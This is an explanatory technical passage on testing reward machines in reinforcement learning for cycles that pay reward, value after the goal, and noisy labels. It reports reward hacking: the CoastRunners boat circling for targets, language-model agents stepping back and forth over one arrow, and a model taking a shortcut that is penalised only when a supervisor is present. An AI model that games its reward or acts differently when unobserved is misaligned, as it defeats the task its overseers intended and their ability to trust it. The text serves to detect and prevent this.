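Reward machines can also call one another, so a machine for a large task can reuse machines for smaller ones. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) treats each call as an option. Its method is also abbreviated HRM but is different from the one above. Learning converged faster with a handwritten hierarchy than with an equivalent single machine, and the paper's algorithm could learn some hierarchies from recorded runs when learning the single machine was not feasible. According to Levina and colleagues, the resulting policy may not be optimal for the whole task, because the agent learns each machine in isolation.

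Saha and colleagues give the first bounds on how quickly hierarchical learning with reward machines converges under average reward. After k rounds of updates, the expected squared error in the Q-values is roughly proportional to 1/k, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many rounds. Each round updates every combination of state and option, which requires a simulator that can start from any state. The bounds also assume that every higher-level policy eventually leads to a single set of recurring states, whatever the starting state. The algorithm converges to the best policy that chooses among the given options, but it doesn't correct the options themselves. If the "fetch coffee" option always goes to the wrong cell, the algorithm finds the best policy available with that faulty option.

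Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, compare plain Q-learning and DQN with learners that use reward machines. They find that the machines help, but they don't test a hierarchical method. An appendix to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* reports results for a deep hierarchical agent based on the code of Toro Icarte and colleagues. That agent had the machine's structure from the start, but it did much worse than an agent that had to infer the machine during training.

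In robotics, momentum makes it hard to join separately trained policies, as it did for the cheetah at the end of each lap. *Learning Multi-Phase Robot Loco-Manipulation via Phase-Conditioned Policy Optimization* (2026) studies robots that walk and handle objects at the same time. When control switches between policies, the robot is still moving and its contacts with the ground and the object are changing, so it is hard to define a stable state in which the next policy can start. The paper's method still divides the task into phases but trains a single policy for all of them, much as CRM trains one network for all machine states.

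## Testing a reward machine before and after training

A designer can check a reward machine before any agent trains on it, because the machine is a short list of states and edges. Some faults show up only in a trained agent's behaviour, so testing continues after training.

Suppose a designer wants the agent to deliver one coffee and adds a reward of 0.2 for picking it up. The agent can also empty the cup into a bin, which returns the machine to "no coffee". The designer copies the pick-up edge to the "delivered" state so that the machine tracks any further coffee the agent carries.

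| Machine state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee) | coffee | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee) | office | u₂ | 1 |
| u₁ | bin | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |
| u₂ (delivered) | coffee | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₂ | anything else | u₂ | 0 |

### Cycles with a positive total

A cycle is a sequence of edges that leads from a machine state back to itself. If the environment allows the right labels, an agent can follow the cycle forever, so the designer should add up the rewards on each one. This machine has five cycles. The three "anything else" loops give 0. The designer didn't intend the other two: picking up coffee and throwing it away, which gives 0.2 per round, and delivering coffee and fetching another, which gives 1.2.

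A large machine can have too many cycles to list by hand. To find out whether any of them has a positive total, software can give every state a value of 0 and repeat the update

v(u) ← max( v(u), max_σ [δ_r(u, σ) + v(δ_u(u, σ))] )

without discounting. In a machine with n states, including terminal ones, a route that never repeats a state has at most n − 1 edges. If any value still rises in round n, the machine must have a cycle with a positive total. In the example, the value of u₀ rises from 1.2 to 1.4 in round 3.

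Some such cycles are intended. In the cheetah task of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the machine gives a reward of 1,000 for every lap because the task is to run laps.

### The best return after the goal

If the task is meant to end, the designer also needs to know how much an agent could earn after the goal. The value iteration used earlier for shaping rewards, with labels as free choices, gives this number. At γ = 0.9, the best plan in the example is to keep delivering, so

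v(u₁) = 1 + 0.9 v(u₂)

v(u₂) = 0.2 + 0.9 v(u₁)

which gives v(u₁) ≈ 6.21 and v(u₂) ≈ 5.79. The value after the delivery should be 0. Instead it is more than five times the reward for the delivery, and an agent could lose up to that much if someone stopped it.

The agent can't choose its labels in a real environment, so this value is an upper limit. If it is 0, the agent can't get a positive return after the goal in any environment, as long as the labels are correct. If it is positive, the designer has to check whether the labels that produce it can occur in the environment. A negative value is also a fault, because the agent would then get a higher return by being stopped.

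The designer repairs the machine by redirecting the delivery edge to a terminal state. The value after the delivery is then 0, v(u₁) is 1 and v(u₀) is 1.1. The bin cycle remains, but these values don't reveal it, because with free labels the office is always one step away and delivering is the best choice.

On a real map, the bin cycle can be worth more than delivering the coffee. If the bin is next to the coffee cell, an agent in the coffee cell with a full cup can throw the coffee away and fetch another every two moves, which is worth 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.95. A delivery that takes two moves is worth 0.9, so an optimal agent delivers only if the office is right next to the coffee. The designer therefore needs the list of cycles as well as the value after the goal.

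A penalty of 0.2 for throwing coffee away fixes this cycle. The cycle's rewards then sum to 0, and with discounting the agent loses 0.2 now and gains a later reward worth at most 0.18.

### Environments that keep running

Training software may fail to end the episode when the machine reaches a terminal state. For example, it may reset the machine to u₀ while the environment continues, so the agent can repeat a delivery that should be rewarded only once. The designer can test for this by running the labels {coffee}, {office}, {coffee}, {office} through the complete training software and adding up the rewards. The total should be 1.2 for the repaired machine. If it is 2.4, the agent can collect the reward twice.

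A physical robot still needs a controller after the episode ends, but its Q-table has no entries for terminal machine states. The designer has to choose another controller, such as a fixed rule that sends the robot to its charger.

### Running the trained agent past the goal

After training, the designer should let the agent keep running past the goal, unless reaching the goal ends the episode in the actual task. Fifty more steps cover over 99% of the discounted value of a steady reward at γ = 0.9, and 500 steps do at γ = 0.99. The designer should log the reward earned before and after the goal separately, and count how often the agent takes each rewarded edge.

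The evaluation should also record whether the agent succeeded, using a measure that doesn't depend on the machine's labels, such as a person's judgement or the simulator's internal state. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that the true measure of a task is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and that designers often replace it with denser rewards found by trial and error. The sparse measure still works well for testing. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else, the average undiscounted return should equal the success rate.

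| Pattern in the log | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Reward continues after the goal, wherever the agent goes | A paying sink |
| Reward continues only while the agent stays in one place | A condition on the present state where the designer meant an event |
| The agent takes the delivery edge several times in one run | A looping reward transition, or software that resets only the machine |
| The return is high, success is near 0 and one rewarded edge recurs | A paying cycle before the goal |
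| The return is above the success rate, with one payment per run | False goal labels |
| The return is below the success rate | Missed or late labels |
| Runs get shorter but success does not rise | Step penalties that make failing cheaper than continuing |
| Return and success are both low, and the machine passes every check | The agent has not learned the task |

The return alone doesn't show whether an agent makes the delivery. In a run of 1,000 steps, an agent on the bin cycle picks up about 500 coffees and gets a return of 100, while an agent that makes the delivery gets 1.2.

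### Agents that circled for reward

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of an agent circling for reward in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

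If someone had written the boat race's scoring as a reward machine, the cycle test would have found a loop that gives reward for every target. Checking the value after the goal would not have helped, because the boat never finished. After training, comparing the score with the finishing rate would have exposed the problem. One repair is to give the machine a new state for each target, so that each target gives reward only once per race.

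DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. Randløv and Alstrøm made the same mistake in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Written as a reward machine, this reward has a cycle with a positive total, because moving closer is rewarded and moving away is not penalized. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced such bugs to shaping rewards that are not potential-based.

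Language models can also learn to earn reward without doing the intended task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small test worlds into text. In one, called Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and a hidden score measures whether it completes laps. When they trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

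A much larger model, which the researchers had not trained on the game, completed laps and got a hidden score of 48 but a visible reward of only 24. The visible reward therefore hardly distinguishes completing laps from moving back and forth, while a lap count does so immediately. The cycle test would have found the back-and-forth loop before training. A machine with one state per arrow would remove the loop, because each arrow would give a reward only after the previous one.

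Changing the training method did not help. A small bonus for varied outputs did not remove the loop, and a larger one made the models incoherent.

In another of these worlds, the agent has to cross an island to a goal and receives a reward of -1 per step. Reaching the goal or entering the water ends the episode. Most of the trained models headed for the water, probably because they mistook it for the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because short episodes lost less reward than long, unsuccessful searches. The designer can anticipate this problem by comparing the return for failing immediately with the return for searching until the time limit.

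### When the labels are wrong

The checks before training assume correct labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues make the same assumption and call it unrealistic for many real-world problems.

Suppose the goal detector gives a false signal with probability 1% at each step, and the machine is in a state where that signal completes the task. The probability of a false completion within 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

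If the machine then terminates, an agent that does nothing earns a total reward of at most 1. If the machine instead enters a sink state that gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, the same agent earns about 901 on average in a run of 1,000 steps.

False signals can also change what the agent does. If they are equally likely everywhere, the agent still gains by making the delivery. But suppose only one cell gives a false office signal, 10% of the time. At γ = 0.9, waiting there with coffee is worth about 0.53, the same as waiting at the door that opens one time in ten. A real delivery that takes eight moves is worth 0.48, so an optimal agent stays in that cell instead of delivering the coffee.

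To measure the rate of false signals, the designer can put the machine in the "coffee" state and keep the agent away from the office, so that any delivery the machine registers is false. After 300 steps without a false delivery, the designer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A 1% rate is still far too high for a sink state that gives reward. To keep the risk of a false completion below 1% over 1,000 steps, the rate must be below about 1 in 100,000, and confirming this takes about 300,000 steps without a false signal.

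The designer can also require two signals in a row. This cuts the risk over 100 steps from 63% to about 1% if errors at different steps are independent, but barely reduces it if the same reflection causes a false detection at every step.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied the effect of such linked errors. In their example, a mining robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. For one cell, the estimated probability of gold is 0.3. If software treats every dig there as independent evidence, its estimate of the probability that the robot has gold rises to 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten (1 − 0.7^k after k digs). The true probability remains 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does.

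The agent trained with this software repeatedly dug in the same cell. In a second task, the agent had to make sure a kitchen was clean before leaving the house. It often stayed in the foyer while the estimated probability that all the chores were done became high.

Li and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating the machine state from the whole history. On all four of their tasks, agents using this method did about as well as agents that saw the true labels. Agents with a memory but no reward machine made little progress. In three of the tasks, a neural network made the estimate, and it had to be trained on recordings labeled with the true machine states. Such recordings may be hard to obtain.

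*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* presents a method that learns the reward machine from noisy recordings, without true labels, while training the agent. The method uses Bayes' rule to convert each sensor signal into a probability. For example, a coffee sensor might be right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. On a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee, a positive signal has only a 0.65 probability of being correct, because any of the other 106 cells can cause a false alarm.

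The experiments covered three office tasks and three tasks with moving balls. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first required events were noisy, and their signals were correct with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8.

- At 0.8, the method performed about as well as a handwritten machine on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, visiting A, B, C and D in order, one difficult set of maps lowered its average.
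- An earlier method that takes every label at face value solved five tasks with perfect sensors but did much worse with noise.
- A network with memory but no reward machine failed on all three office tasks, even with perfect sensors.

Longer tasks were harder. At 0.8, agents could reliably visit up to three places in order. Performance began to fall at four places and dropped sharply at five, because error-free recordings became rare.

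When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. The handwritten machine has a transition for getting and delivering coffee in a single step, so false signals from the two sensors raise the estimated probability of success at every step. The software ends the episode when the probability that the task has succeeded or failed reaches 0.5, so it could stop a run before the coffee is delivered. If the probability of a false completion were 1% per step, the episode would end after 69 steps. A machine that is correct for perfect labels may therefore be a poor choice for noisy ones.

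The method still treats correlated errors as independent. If the agent waits in the coffee cell, two more signals raise its estimated probability of having coffee from 0.65 to 0.96. The researchers saw little practical effect, but they reward the agent for any rise in the estimated probability of success, so it could in principle earn reward by rereading a doubtful office signal. Comparing the return with an independently measured success rate would reveal this.

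The method also assumes that the software receives a reliable signal of when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, for example from a person. A learned machine can leave out a necessary step. If the agent can only reach the office by passing the coffee, the learned machine may reward reaching the office and ignore the coffee. The designer can test for this by giving the machine {office} alone as input, which should produce no reward.

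### Harm that the labels leave out

None of these checks can find a problem in something that has no label. Suppose the designer of the coffee task leaves "decoration" out of the events. The machine has no cycle that gives reward, its value after the delivery is 0, and the trained agent's return equals its success rate, but the agent still breaks every decoration on its shortest route.

Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may forget to penalize a harmful change, and that a policy optimal for the written reward may then cause it. They say that reward machines don't solve this problem in general, but may make it easier to specify behaviour that extends over time.

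Çağatan and Zhao's results illustrate how large the gap between visible reward and hidden score can be. In a box-pushing game, where the hidden score also reflects moves the agent can't undo, GPT-5-mini had a visible reward of 41 and a hidden score of 35. In another environment, the agent can take a shortcut that lowers its visible reward only when a supervisor is present. There, the same model had a visible reward of 28 and a hidden score of 13.

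These gaps are measurable only because the designers of the test worlds decided in advance what counted as harm. For a new task, people can compare the environment before and after a run and look for changes that the task didn't require.

A good score can also be misleading. One of the worlds contains a tile that may shut the agent down, and the hidden score is high if the agent doesn't try to avoid the tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, about the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it walked into the tile because it had mistaken it for an object to collect. When the tile shut it down, it concluded that it had picked up the object.
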